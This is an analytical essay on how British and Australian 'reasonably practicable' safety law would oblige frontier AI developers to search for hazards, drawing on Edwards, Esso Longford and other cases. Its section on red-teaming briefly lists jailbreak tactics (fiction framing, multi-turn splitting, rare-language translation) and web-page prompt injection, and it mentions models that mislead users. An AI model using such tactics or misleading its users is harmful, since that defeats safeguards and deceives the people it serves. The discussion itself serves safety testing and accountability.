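# How much searching for hazards reasonable practicability requires of frontier AI developers

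## Reasonable practicability and the ways developers look for hazards

British law uses the standard of reasonable practicability to decide how much an organisation must do about the dangers its work creates. Anyone the standard applies to must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The standard covers factories, railways and nuclear power stations, and Australian work safety law uses the same phrase. Statutes usually use "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers tend to use "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the same tests to both.

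Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train a model on a very large body of data and learn much of what it can do afterwards, by testing it. Some of what they learn is alarming, such as that the model is skilled at breaking into computer systems or tends to mislead its users. The hazard search is all the work that goes into discovering such things. A developer can always run one more test, so a duty to look for everything would never end. How much a developer must search is therefore a question of degree, which is the kind of question the reasonable practicability standard is designed to answer.

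### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

The leading case concerns Joseph Edwards, a timberman killed in a coal mine when a large part of the side of an underground road fell on him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a smooth, slippery face in the rock that does not bind to the material next to it. This one was a fossilised tree, and there was no visible sign of it on the wall. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and excused a failure only if the owner proved that preventing it was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that nobody could tell which walls hid a defect, so the only real precaution was to prop or line every road in every mine, which it said was an impossible burden.

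The Court of Appeal found against the Board in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A mine owner must therefore take a precaution even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. In its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, HSE took this to mean that the bias towards safety grows with the risk, though it conceded that no authoritative case law settles the point. It gave no formula for how far the sacrifice must outweigh the risk before the owner is excused.

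The Board had the burden of proof and lost for lack of evidence. Its officials "had never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably have supported this road, although more than half the existing roads already had artificial support, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a digest by a British legal advice body. The Board produced no costs for timbering the road, which was only four hundred yards long, and no adequate comparison of risk and sacrifice for its mines as a whole. Asquith also held that the owner must weigh the two before the accident. A developer judged in this way could not rely on a calculation that its lawyers put together after the harm, or defend itself by saying that the question had never come up.

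HSE counted the costs of installation, running and maintenance, as well as lost productivity and temporary shutdowns. It left out the duty-holder's ability to pay, so a start-up and a trillion-dollar company would face the same test.

In everyday cases, inspectors compare what they see with relevant good practice, meaning established precautions that the regulator already accepts as sufficient. A duty-holder has to weigh risk against sacrifice explicitly only where no such practice clearly fits. HSE warned that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily a good one. That warning matters in frontier AI because each of the handful of leading firms can cite the others' practice to justify its own.

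### The standing of the test today

Those 2001 guidelines are now archived, and HSE says on a page updated in June 2025 that it is reviewing them. On the same page, HSE says it has "no intent to change the principles" of the Tolerability of Risk framework, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It makes no such promise there about its guidelines on reasonable practicability. They remain a good record of how the regulator read the cases for two decades, but a weak basis for predicting what it will publish next.

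The requirement that disproportion be "gross" is also disputed. In *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about hearing loss among knitting industry workers, one of the judges called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the remark with approval. Nail writes for Burges Salmon, a law firm that had urged the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to drop the test. In November 2025 the taskforce recommended replacing it with a plain question of what is proportionate.

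The UK government, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), instead noted that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and undertook to define the term for nuclear employers by the end of 2026. (Its summary of the case law reverses the test by requiring that the benefit not be disproportionate to the cost.) The wider reform programme has fallen behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. These probably did not include the definition of gross disproportion, which was not yet due. The Edwards wording is still the usual statement of the test, and a change for nuclear employers would not automatically apply to anyone else.

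No known decision of a court or regulator applies this standard to the release of a frontier AI model. The nearest official statement concerns ordinary workplaces. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board papers that duty-holders must identify and manage the risks there, including those from the use of AI. Installing an AI scheduling tool in a factory is very different from deciding whether to release a new model.

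The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists possible safety practices for developers and gives "as low as reasonably practicable" as one criterion a company might use for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. The government said it was not mandating any of these practices. This report therefore uses reasonable practicability mainly to judge whether a developer did enough, whether or not anyone could sue or prosecute it for doing less.

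### Hazards that nobody has found

Safety regulators distinguish hazard from risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm arising from something's intrinsic properties or disposition, and risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a particular way. A drum of solvent is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how much solvent there is, who works nearby and whether anyone smokes. For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to write working attack software, and the risk would depend on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. The hazard could also lie in the system around the model, for example in an approval step that a busy employee clicks through without reading.

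HSE then distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Uncertainty means that people have identified the factors at work but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or what form it would take. Ignorance is a lack of awareness of the factors themselves, which HSE calls a well-recognised weakness of risk assessment because the list of hazards may be incomplete. More data and better models can narrow uncertainty. HSE recommends addressing ignorance by involving a wide range of disciplines and interested groups, and by exposing one's thinking to other views early.

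Edwards concerned uncertainty about a known hazard. Miners knew about glassy slants and had on rare occasions seen them in that road, but nobody knew where the next one lay. The Board could have estimated how often such falls happen, how many men walk the roads and what timber costs, and then weighed the risk against the cost. An undiscovered hazard can't be weighed this way because there is no estimate of the risk to compare with the cost.

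A hypothetical developer tests its new model for help with biological weapons and hacking, but nobody thinks to check whether it can identify the person behind an anonymous account from their writing style. The model can do this very well, and stalkers and secret police would find it useful. A safeguard against such requests would cost £2 million. Had the staff known of the ability, they might have put the chance of serious harm at one in ten and the size of the harm at £50 million, an expected loss of £5 million. A safeguard that removed four-fifths of that loss would be worth £4 million, twice its cost, and the developer would plainly be obliged to adopt it. But the staff do not know of the ability, so they have no estimate of the loss. If they treat the missing estimate as zero, any spending on the safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

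On that reading, the test rewards developers for searching less, because they then owe fewer precautions. HSE partly removes this incentive in its own assessments by not treating "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", although it allows that a persistent lack of evidence may mean something after thorough efforts to find it.

HSE's guidance also helps the developer by expecting duty-holders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because a duty to address every hazard in a workplace would be "excessive and largely useless". A developer could say that nobody foresaw the unmasking of anonymous writers, but whether that excuse is valid depends on what a reasonable search would have found.

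The solution is to treat the search itself as a precaution and weigh its cost against the risk. A week of tests on anonymous writing, for example, might have cost £50,000. Whether safety statutes require such research is a matter of legal interpretation, and valuing a test before its result is known takes some decision theory. But the sacrifice is easy to estimate, because developers know what their tests cost.

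### How developers search

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to discover how it can. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A tester might ask for forbidden instructions outright, then disguise the request as fiction, spread it over twenty innocent-looking messages or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. If the model can browse the web, the tester might plant malicious instructions on a page it will read. Developers also use other AI models to generate thousands of attacks. Good red-teamers investigate anything that looks odd, so they sometimes find hazards that nobody had listed. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much harder to interpret.

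Capability elicitation is the attempt to bring out the most that a model can do. A bare question often understates this, so testers improve the instructions, supply worked examples, connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about ability, so testers often use a version without this training. More computing power also allows more attempts. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts looks harmless in a single trial, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. One success is enough for someone who can recognise a correct answer. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation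 would have shown. Elicitation mostly addresses uncertainty, in HSE's sense, because someone must think of an ability before anyone can measure it.

Structured hazard analysis starts from a description of the system and doesn't require running the model. The best-known form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant's design item by item and applies a fixed set of guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") to each condition, which gives deviations such as no flow in a pipe or more pressure in a vessel. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing protections. A team could study an AI agent that edits a company's files in the same way. If the agent must ask a person before it deletes anything, the team would consider what happens if the request never arrives, arrives after the deletion,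 or is answered by another AI agent. Such a study can begin before training and produces a list of things to test. The fixed procedure helps the team find hazards beyond those that come to mind first, but the team will still miss any that none of its members can imagine.

Outside testing is done by people who do not work for the developer, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, independent evaluators, academics, and members of the public who collect a reward for each flaw they report. They may use any of the methods above. How much they can find depends heavily on their access. Some have only the access a paying customer gets, while others can test an unreleased model, use a version without refusal training, or question staff and read internal results. In 2023 the UK government valued outside evaluation mainly as a check on developers' claims about their own systems.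 HSE's remedy for ignorance suggests another reason for it. A stalking victim or a bank's fraud investigator knows of ways to do harm that machine-learning engineers may never have heard of, and either might have thought to ask about anonymous accounts.

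## Whether the duty to reduce risk includes a duty to search for it

The usual argument for a duty to search is that an organisation must reduce the risks it creates so far as is reasonably practicable, and it cannot reduce a risk it does not know about. It must therefore take reasonable steps to find out what risks it is creating. This conclusion is broadly right, but the premises need some correcting, and the corrections affect how much searching a developer must do.

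The duty to reduce "risks" supports a duty to search for them only if it covers risks that nobody has noticed. Edwards suggests that it does, because the Board lost even though the rock had given no visible warning. A 1993 Court of Appeal decision against the trustees of the Science Museum, which HSE cites in its guidelines, also suggests this. The court held that "risk", in an employer's duty to protect the public, means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. That possibility can exist without anyone being aware of it.

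Some precautions reduce risks that nobody has identified. Timber props protect miners from slants that nobody has found. Similarly, an AI developer can release a model to a few hundred customers first, restrict what its agents can access, watch for misuse and keep the means to withdraw the model. But a developer that doesn't know which ability is dangerous can't block that ability alone, so it must either restrict the whole model or leave the risk in place. It can therefore reduce many unknown risks only badly or at great expense. Searching is then an alternative to other precautions, and a company that keeps a model on a few isolated computers may have a duty to search less than one that sells access to millions of people.

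A search also differs from a prop in that it removes no risk by itself. It helps only if it might turn up something the developer would act on. This could lead to a regress, because the developer needs some idea of a risk to decide whether looking for it is worthwhile, and getting that idea might take a search. Developers' general knowledge that models acquire abilities nobody planned is enough to stop the regress, because it makes some searching reasonable before anyone can say what there is to find. The argument establishes a duty to take reasonable steps but leaves open how many.

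### The wording of section 6

British law makes the duty to search explicit for products that people use at work. Under section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety, anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its design and construction make it safe while people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. Subsection (1)(b) also requires them to carry out or arrange any testing and examination necessary to perform that duty.

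Subsection (2) goes further, though it covers only designers and manufacturers. They must do "any necessary research with a view to the discovery" of risks to health or safety that the design or article may create. The research must also aim to eliminate or minimise those risks, and the subsection attaches "so far as is reasonably practicable" only to this second aim. Subsection (5) imposes much the same duty on manufacturers of substances, with the qualifying words in the same place.

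On a strict reading, a designer may decline to remove a risk because removal would cost grossly more than the risk justifies, but may not decline to look for risks because of the cost of looking. Subsection (1)(d), on sending customers updated safety information, offers some support for this reading. It requires such steps as are "necessary" and then adds "so far as is reasonably practicable", which would be redundant if "necessary" already implied a balance of cost against risk. An excuse based on cost also makes more sense after discovery than before it, because a designer cannot weigh the cost of removing a risk without knowing how big the risk is.

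The looser reading starts from the fact that research has to be necessary *for* something. No amount of research finds every risk, so an unlimited duty would put every designer in breach. Breach of section 6 is a crime, and courts are reluctant to read a criminal statute in a way that makes compliance impossible. The word "necessary" could limit the duty if it means the research that a competent designer would insist on before handing the article over. Cost would then matter, at least at the extremes. Subsection (1)(b) supports this reading because it ties testing to a duty that extends only as far as is reasonably practicable.

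The looser reading is more workable, but it doesn't make "necessary" mean "reasonably practicable". A designer could fairly argue that a test was unnecessary because it was very unlikely to reveal anything. The argument that a test was necessary but expensive is much weaker, because the text of subsection (2) gives it little support. No leading case appears to settle the point. Weighing the cost of a search against its benefit is therefore the more lenient approach, and a developer whose search was too small under that approach would usually fail the strict one as well.

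Under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, but only where the duty is qualified by reasonable practicability. If that qualification doesn't cover discovering hazards, the prosecutor presumably has to prove that the missing research was necessary. That could be hard when the developer understands its model far better than the regulator does.

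Subsection (6) spares a designer from repeating testing or research that somebody else did independently, as long as it is reasonable to rely on the results. A firm that builds a warehouse scheduling tool on a bought-in model could rely on the developer's tests of the model's general behaviour, but it could hardly rely on them for a version it had fine-tuned and connected to its forklifts. Similarly, a government institute's tests of one model reveal little about a much more capable successor.

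Subsection (8) lets a customer take over part of the responsibility by promising in writing to take specified precautions. The promise can relieve the supplier of the duty to make the article safe, but not of the research duty in subsection (2). A developer would still have to look for ways its model might mishandle a chemical plant's controls, even if the plant's owner promised to supervise the model.

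### Whether a general-purpose model is an "article for use at work"

In June 2018 the UK government told Parliament that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, has the exchange under the title *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. The question distinguished software that controls physical things, software that designs articles for the workplace and software that supports human decisions affecting health and safety, and the minister, Baroness Buscombe, answered for all three in one sentence. She added that section 6 specifies no testing regime, and that whoever makes or supplies the product must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe".

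Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation that had worked on the question with Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, complained to a committee of MPs that this position had "received little attention". It argued that section 6 covers software for monitoring workers' productivity as well as warehouse robots. An Amazon witness had twice told the committee about improving processes "on the fly", and Carnegie UK wanted to know how companies assess the risks of such rapid software releases. The Department for Work and Pensions was later asked what section 6 testing anyone had done on AI supplied to it. In its reply, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, the department described its collaboration with other government bodies and named no test.

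A minister's answer does not bind a court, and this one left out "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, "whether exclusively or not", or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A general-purpose model could count as equipment, even if people also use it at home. But Parliament wrote the definition in 1974 with physical objects in mind, and most customers never receive a copy of a frontier model. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, which looks more like buying a service. A model built into a robot fits the definition best, as a component. HSE planned to publish new guidance during 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI, which may clarify its view.

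If a model is an article, the duties still concern only health and safety. A stalker's attack on an anonymous writer he has unmasked is harm of that kind, but a fraud that empties her bank account is not. Subsection (1) also applies only while people at work are using or handling the article, which excludes a stalker at home. Subsection (2) has no such limit, and Parliament did not add one in 1987 when it limited the matching duty for substances. A designer's research may therefore have to cover risks outside the workplace, though a court might still read subsection (2) more narrowly, in line with subsection (1).

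Section 6 is also hard to apply because most frontier developers are American. The research duty in subsection (2) does not fall on importers, even though an importer cannot excuse itself by saying that the foreign designer controlled the work. It is also not clear that anyone "imports" a model that runs in a data centre in Texas. Section 6 is therefore more useful as evidence of what Parliament expects from people who make hazardous things than as a ready basis for prosecuting a frontier developer. A company that trains or runs models in Britain also owes the public a general duty under section 3 of the Act. That section does not mention research, so a duty to search under it depends on the three-step argument.

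### What a developer ought to know

Subsection (10) requires courts to disregard a risk that would arise only in circumstances nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If a designer could rely on what it happened to foresee without doing any research, subsection (10) would make subsection (2) ineffective, because a designer who did no research would foresee very little. The two provisions are consistent only if the test is what the designer could have foreseen after the necessary research.

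The answer also depends on how broadly the hazard is described. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a particular model would identify anonymous writers, but describing hazards this narrowly would excuse developers for almost any hazard they missed. A very broad description would excuse almost none, because anyone in the field could have predicted that a model trained on billions of pages would have some unplanned abilities and that some users would abuse them. A sensible court would probably ask something in between, such as whether a reasonable developer would have expected its model to help people track down victims.

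HSE's own limit to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm still covers ordinary misuse, because it includes foreseeable behaviour. In a footnote, HSE adds that whether to consider an unlikely but foreseeable event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences. A developer therefore cannot drop a possible catastrophe from its search merely because it is improbable. HSE justifies the limit by the burden of formally addressing every hazard, which is a weaker objection to a quick look at a long list of possibilities.

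Australian regulators state the duty to search more directly. WorkSafe Victoria's *How WorkSafe applies the law in relation to identifying and understanding hazards* (2007) requires duty-holders to take "all reasonable steps" to identify and understand hazards and risks, "within the available state of knowledge". They must find hazards before they cause an incident, and consider misuse, equipment failure and how hazards might combine. They must look again when circumstances or the state of knowledge change, or when workers raise concerns. For an AI developer, connecting a model to new tools would require another look, as would the publication of a new attack method. The document creates no legal duties, but the regulator has promised not to act inconsistently with the position it sets out. The document draws on four court cases, including the prosecution of Esso over a gas plant explosion.

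WorkSafe Victoria's *How WorkSafe applies the law in relation to Reasonably Practicable* (2007) treats proactively looking for hazards as reasonably practicable for every duty-holder. A developer judged by this guidance could dispute how much it had to search, but not whether it had to search. Under the same guidance, a developer that could not afford an otherwise reasonable precaution should not carry on the activity.

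Most of Australia, but not Victoria, has adopted the model Work Health and Safety Act. Section 18 of the Act lists what to weigh in deciding what is reasonably practicable, including what the person "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about the hazard. Safe Work Australia's *The Meaning of 'Reasonably Practicable'*, an official guideline, measures this by what a reasonable person in the same position, for example in the same industry, would know. People can gain this knowledge by consulting workers, assessing risks, analysing past incidents and reading the scientific literature, and they should look for hazards before the activity starts.

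Section 18 lists cost last, and mentions only the cost of eliminating or minimising the risk, not the cost of finding it. This closely resembles section 6(2) of the British Act, which also expressly applies the cost balance to controlling risks and not to discovering them. Under the Australian wording, the limit on searching comes from "reasonably" in "ought reasonably to know". But the list in section 18 is not exhaustive, so a court could still take the cost of a search into account.

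The phrase "state of knowledge" fits ordinary machinery better than frontier AI. The owner of a metal press can read about its dangers, but a newly trained model may have dangerous abilities that nobody knows about yet. If the state of knowledge meant only published facts about hazards, the first developer to create a hazard would have no duty to address it. It makes more sense to include known methods of finding hazards, such as red-teaming and capability elicitation. A developer would then have to apply established methods to its new model, but would not have to invent better ones. The British Act arguably requires more, because it uses the word "research", and research extends the state of knowledge.

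### The incentive to stay ignorant

If developers were answerable only for hazards they knew about, they could save money by not looking. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models how legal rules affect this choice. In the model, a company does not know how severe the harm from its activity could be. It can pay to find out before deciding how much to spend on precautions, and the liability rule determines whether it must pay for any accident.

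The hypothetical model that might unmask anonymous writers illustrates this. As before, the expected harm is £5 million if the model has the ability, a £2 million safeguard would cut this to £1 million, and a test for the ability costs £50,000. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that the model has the ability, and that the test is always right.

Without the test, the expected harm is a fifth of £5 million, or £1 million. Installing the safeguard without testing would cost more than that, so the developer installs nothing. With the test, the developer spends £50,000 and, one time in five, the safeguard and the remaining harm add another £3 million. The expected total is £650,000, so testing saves society £350,000. The rule determines whether the developer saves anything.

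| When the developer must pay for harm | Its expected cost without the test | Its expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always (strict liability) | £1,000,000 | £650,000 |
| Only if it knew of the ability and did not install the safeguard | £0 | £450,000 |
| If it knew, or ought to have known, and did not install the safeguard | £1,000,000 | £450,000 |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, a developer that tests must pay for the test and sometimes for the safeguard, while one that doesn't test pays nothing. Not testing saves the developer £450,000 but raises potential victims' expected loss by £800,000, from £200,000 to £1 million. Testing becomes the cheaper choice again if the developer is liable for what it ought to have known.

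American courts have applied the same idea to equipment for detecting danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver and so could not pick up storm warnings. The court found a breach of duty even though most tugs lacked a receiver, because one was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

Courts also often treat someone who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. That would apply to a developer who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not to one who never suspected anything.

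*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's finding that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks. The effect of a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was at fault, depends on details such as whether the court examines the company's decision to become informed as well as its precautions. In separate work, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even encourage too much investigation. In the example, a developer facing the ought-to-have-known rule would pay up to £600,000 for a test that is worth only £400,000 to society. It would pay the extra £200,000 because testing and installing the safeguard frees it from liability for the £200,000 of harm that remains. A court can correct this by asking whether the test was worth its cost. An exact correction might not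 suit British law, since the gross disproportion standard is meant to require some spending beyond the benefit.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can bring back the incentive to stay ignorant for companies that dislike financial risk, even when information is free. A company that investigates may discover that it needs expensive precautions, whereas one that stays ignorant can pay a fixed premium that covers it whether the activity turns out to be safe or dangerous. A frontier developer takes little financial risk by running a test that might reveal the need for a £2 million safeguard, but much more by running one that could stop the release of its main product. The effect could therefore matter most for the gravest hazards. The result does not apply to penalties that nobody can insure against, such as imprisonment.

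Liability for what a developer ought to have known also works only if courts impose it reliably. Someone has to show that a reasonable search would have found the hazard, and if they succeed less than 45 per cent of the time in the example, ignorance is again cheaper. The developer's own test records can make this worse, because an opponent can use them to show what it knew and when, and to argue that its safeguard was inadequate. If the developer always had to pay for the remaining harm as well because of these records, testing would cost it £650,000, and ignorance would be cheaper unless courts held liable at least 65 per cent of the developers who failed to look.

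One reply is to protect findings that a developer discloses, for instance by stopping opponents from using a safety report against the company that filed it. Protecting only the report would bring the threshold in the example back down to 45 per cent. If the protection also excused the developer for ignoring what it had found, the developer would pay £50,000 for the test and install nothing, and the expected harm would return to £1 million. The protection should therefore cover searching for hazards and disclosing them, but not failing to act on them.

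Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good governance records could help nuclear operators in court and in buying insurance. They also cite a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" beneath formal compliance. This evidence comes from another industry and mainly concerns companies that act on what they find. Records rightly count against a company that finds a serious hazard and releases the model regardless.

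In Britain, a developer would also need records to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board failed to prove this in Edwards.

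## When an undiscovered hazard shows that the search was too limited

Courts that penalise defendants for not knowing about a hazard need a way to tell a careless search from an unlucky one. Every search misses something, so a missed hazard proves little by itself. Courts have faced this problem in cases about chemicals, asbestos, anaesthetics and a derelict flour mill. The most useful case is the Australian prosecution of Esso over a gas explosion, because the first charge was that Esso had not looked for the hazard properly.

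### The study that Esso planned and never did

Esso Australia processed natural gas at Longford in Victoria. In Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three plants there, hot oil passed through a steel vessel to warm a colder stream of oil. On the morning of 25 September 1998, the pumps that circulated the hot oil stopped, and the operators could not restart them for hours. Cold liquid kept flowing, and the vessel cooled from its normal temperature of about 100°C to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. Shortly after noon the operators restarted a pump, hot oil entered the vessel, and the sudden stress cracked a weld. The escaping vapour exploded. The accident killed two men and injured eight, according to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*.

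The people running the plant that day had more than 200 years' combined experience of it. An engineer who worked on the inquiry recalled in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) that they still saw the loss of hot oil purely as a production problem.

Since the early 1990s, Esso's procedures had required a HAZOP on every major existing plant. Esso had completed the studies for Gas Plants 2 and 3. Its American parent, Exxon, had told its affiliates to study any plant more than 20 years old, and Gas Plant 1 dated from 1969. Esso budgeted for the Gas Plant 1 study every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out. A Royal Commission found no satisfactory explanation for this failure.

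The plan even did some harm, because Esso expected the HAZOP to cover process hazards such as low temperatures, and a broader risk assessment in 1994 therefore concentrated on other dangers. Esso would have reassessed the plant in 1997 under the old timetable, but in 1996 it moved every site to a five-year cycle, which delayed the next assessment until 1999.

The guide words in Esso's method included "no flow", "low temperatures" and "high level", which describe what went wrong quite well. The Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident. Some knowledge of the hazard already existed. An out-of-date manual included an instruction to shut down part of the plant if the hot oil stopped flowing, but didn't explain why. A navy-trained fitter recognised the danger on the day and cycled away from it. A similar loss of flow a month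 earlier had ended safely, and nobody had reported it.

In June 2001 a jury convicted Esso of 11 workplace safety offences, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001). The law required employers to provide a safe workplace "so far as is practicable". O'Meara (2001) explains in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice* that, to convict on the first count, the jury had to be satisfied that the hazard of cold, brittle steel existed and that Esso had a practicable means of identifying it but did not use it.

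Before the trial, the judge ruled that the prosecution had to name the method Esso could have used to identify the hazard, not merely assert that Esso could have identified it. The prosecution named HAZOP and argued that a competent team using it would, beyond reasonable doubt, have found the hazard.

Esso's expert witness replied that nobody can predict or guarantee what a HAZOP will find, because so much depends on the people in the team. That is true of every search method, so if it were a complete defence, nobody would ever have to search. The argument is stronger where finding the hazard would have taken an unusually gifted team. At Longford, an ordinary team working through the guide words would have had to ask what happens when the hot oil stops flowing, and engineers already knew that extreme cold makes steel brittle. O'Meara thought the verdict would make it easier to pursue other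 employers who fail to identify hazards in complex plants. It may in practice, but a jury gives no reasons, and its finding about one plant does not bind a court considering another.

The charge covered the whole period from 1 January 1993 to the day of the explosion. The prosecution did not have to prove that the vessel had burst or had ever become cold, because the vessel could turn brittle whenever the plant was running. A prosecutor could in principle have brought the same charge in 1996, before the explosion. By the same logic, an AI developer's search can be too limited even if its model has never hurt anyone. The judge called hazard identification in such a plant "obvious and fundamental" and imposed the maximum fine for this count, A$250,000 of the A$2 million total.

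Esso was an easy case in one respect, because it skipped the HAZOP altogether. O'Meara wondered what would happen to the engineers if they had done the HAZOP and missed the hazard. Frontier developers all test their models, so they are more often in the position of having searched and missed something. An earlier episode at Longford is closer to their situation. In 1997, a team assessing some modifications noticed that cold liquid could spill over into the oil stream, but dismissed this as insignificant and did not examine what the liquid might do to the vessels downstream. The Victorian Coroner concluded that Esso's risk assessments of changes like this one were either inadequate or missing.

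### What a manufacturer has to read and test

The easiest way to search for hazards is to read what other people have already found. BDH Chemicals sold the chemical boron tribromide in glass ampoules whose label warned only of "harmful vapour". One customer was Vacwell Engineering, which made vacuum equipment in south London. In April 1966 a visiting Soviet scientist there dropped one ampoule and broke others, according to a local newspaper report reproduced by Mitcham History Notes. The chemical reacts violently with water, and the explosion killed him.

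BDH's staff had consulted modern reference works, which did not mention the danger of explosion, but they missed a warning that a chemist had published in the nineteenth century. The High Court found BDH negligent in 1969. LawTeacher's *Vacwell Engineering Co v BDH Chemicals* (2019) summarises the ruling as saying that a manufacturer should maintain a proper system for researching a product's hazards before selling it. BDH also had to pay for the full damage, although nobody could have foreseen the size of the explosion, because damage of that kind was foreseeable.

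The judge criticised the way BDH searched for such warnings, which is a much broader complaint than one employee's oversight. A developer that asks whoever is free to skim a few recent papers before a release would have the same weakness. The law allows some delay. *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (1988), a legal article on hazards that nobody could have discovered, describes a 1953 case in which the Court of Appeal excused a doctor who had not acted on an article published six months earlier. Frontier developers would struggle to justify a six-month delay, because their AI systems can read a week's papers overnight.

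Relying on someone else's tests is also risky. The same article describes a sports car maker that fitted Ford engines with a carburettor that Ford had used for about twelve years, and which caused a fire. The car maker said it was entitled to rely on a reputable supplier, but the Court of Appeal held that it should have run its own tests, because the risk was substantial and avoiding it would have cost little.

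American courts have put the duty to test more strongly. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of the diseases it caused. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. It held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", who must keep up with scientific discoveries. The court considered it even more important that manufacturers test their products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". None of the manufacturers had ever tested the effect of its products on the workers who used them, or checked whether these workers breathed more dust than the recommended limit.

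The court also held that a manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". A 1945 survey of shipyard insulation workers, which was in evidence, shows why. It found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In 1965 researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers, many of whom had been in the trade much longer, and found evidence of asbestosis in almost half.

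Borel needs some care as a precedent for AI. British courts do not have to follow the decision, which applied Texas law. Doctors had recognised asbestosis decades before, so the manufacturers could have learned most of what they needed from published work. The court's remarks on testing went further than the case strictly required. But those remarks fit frontier AI better than the facts of Vacwell do, because no published work describes what a newly trained model can do.

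### Hazards that a reasonable search would miss

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. Their spinal anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had inspected each ampoule and noticed nothing. A strong dye in the phenol would have revealed the leak, and some other hospitals used one.

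In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), all three judges in the England and Wales Court of Appeal rejected a claim of negligence over anaesthetic ampoules with invisible cracks, although a dye that would have exposed the danger would have cost almost nothing. Lord Justice Somervell described the burden on the doctor as "the speaking of a sentence". But competent anaesthetists in 1947, when the accident happened, did not know that ampoules could have invisible cracks, and a textbook first drew the British profession's attention to the danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". Even a very cheap precaution may therefore not be required if nobody in the defendant's position had a reason to think of it.

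The case was closer than Denning's phrase suggests. *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* points out that two American publications had advised guarding against such cracks the year before the accident, and that at least one research laboratory did so. The article raises the question of whether the defence would have succeeded if Graham had needed to prove that the danger was undiscoverable.

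The defendants also differed. Graham was a visiting anaesthetist who had adopted his senior colleague's method, while BDH sold unusual chemicals for profit and had staff to research them. A frontier developer is much more like BDH than Graham.

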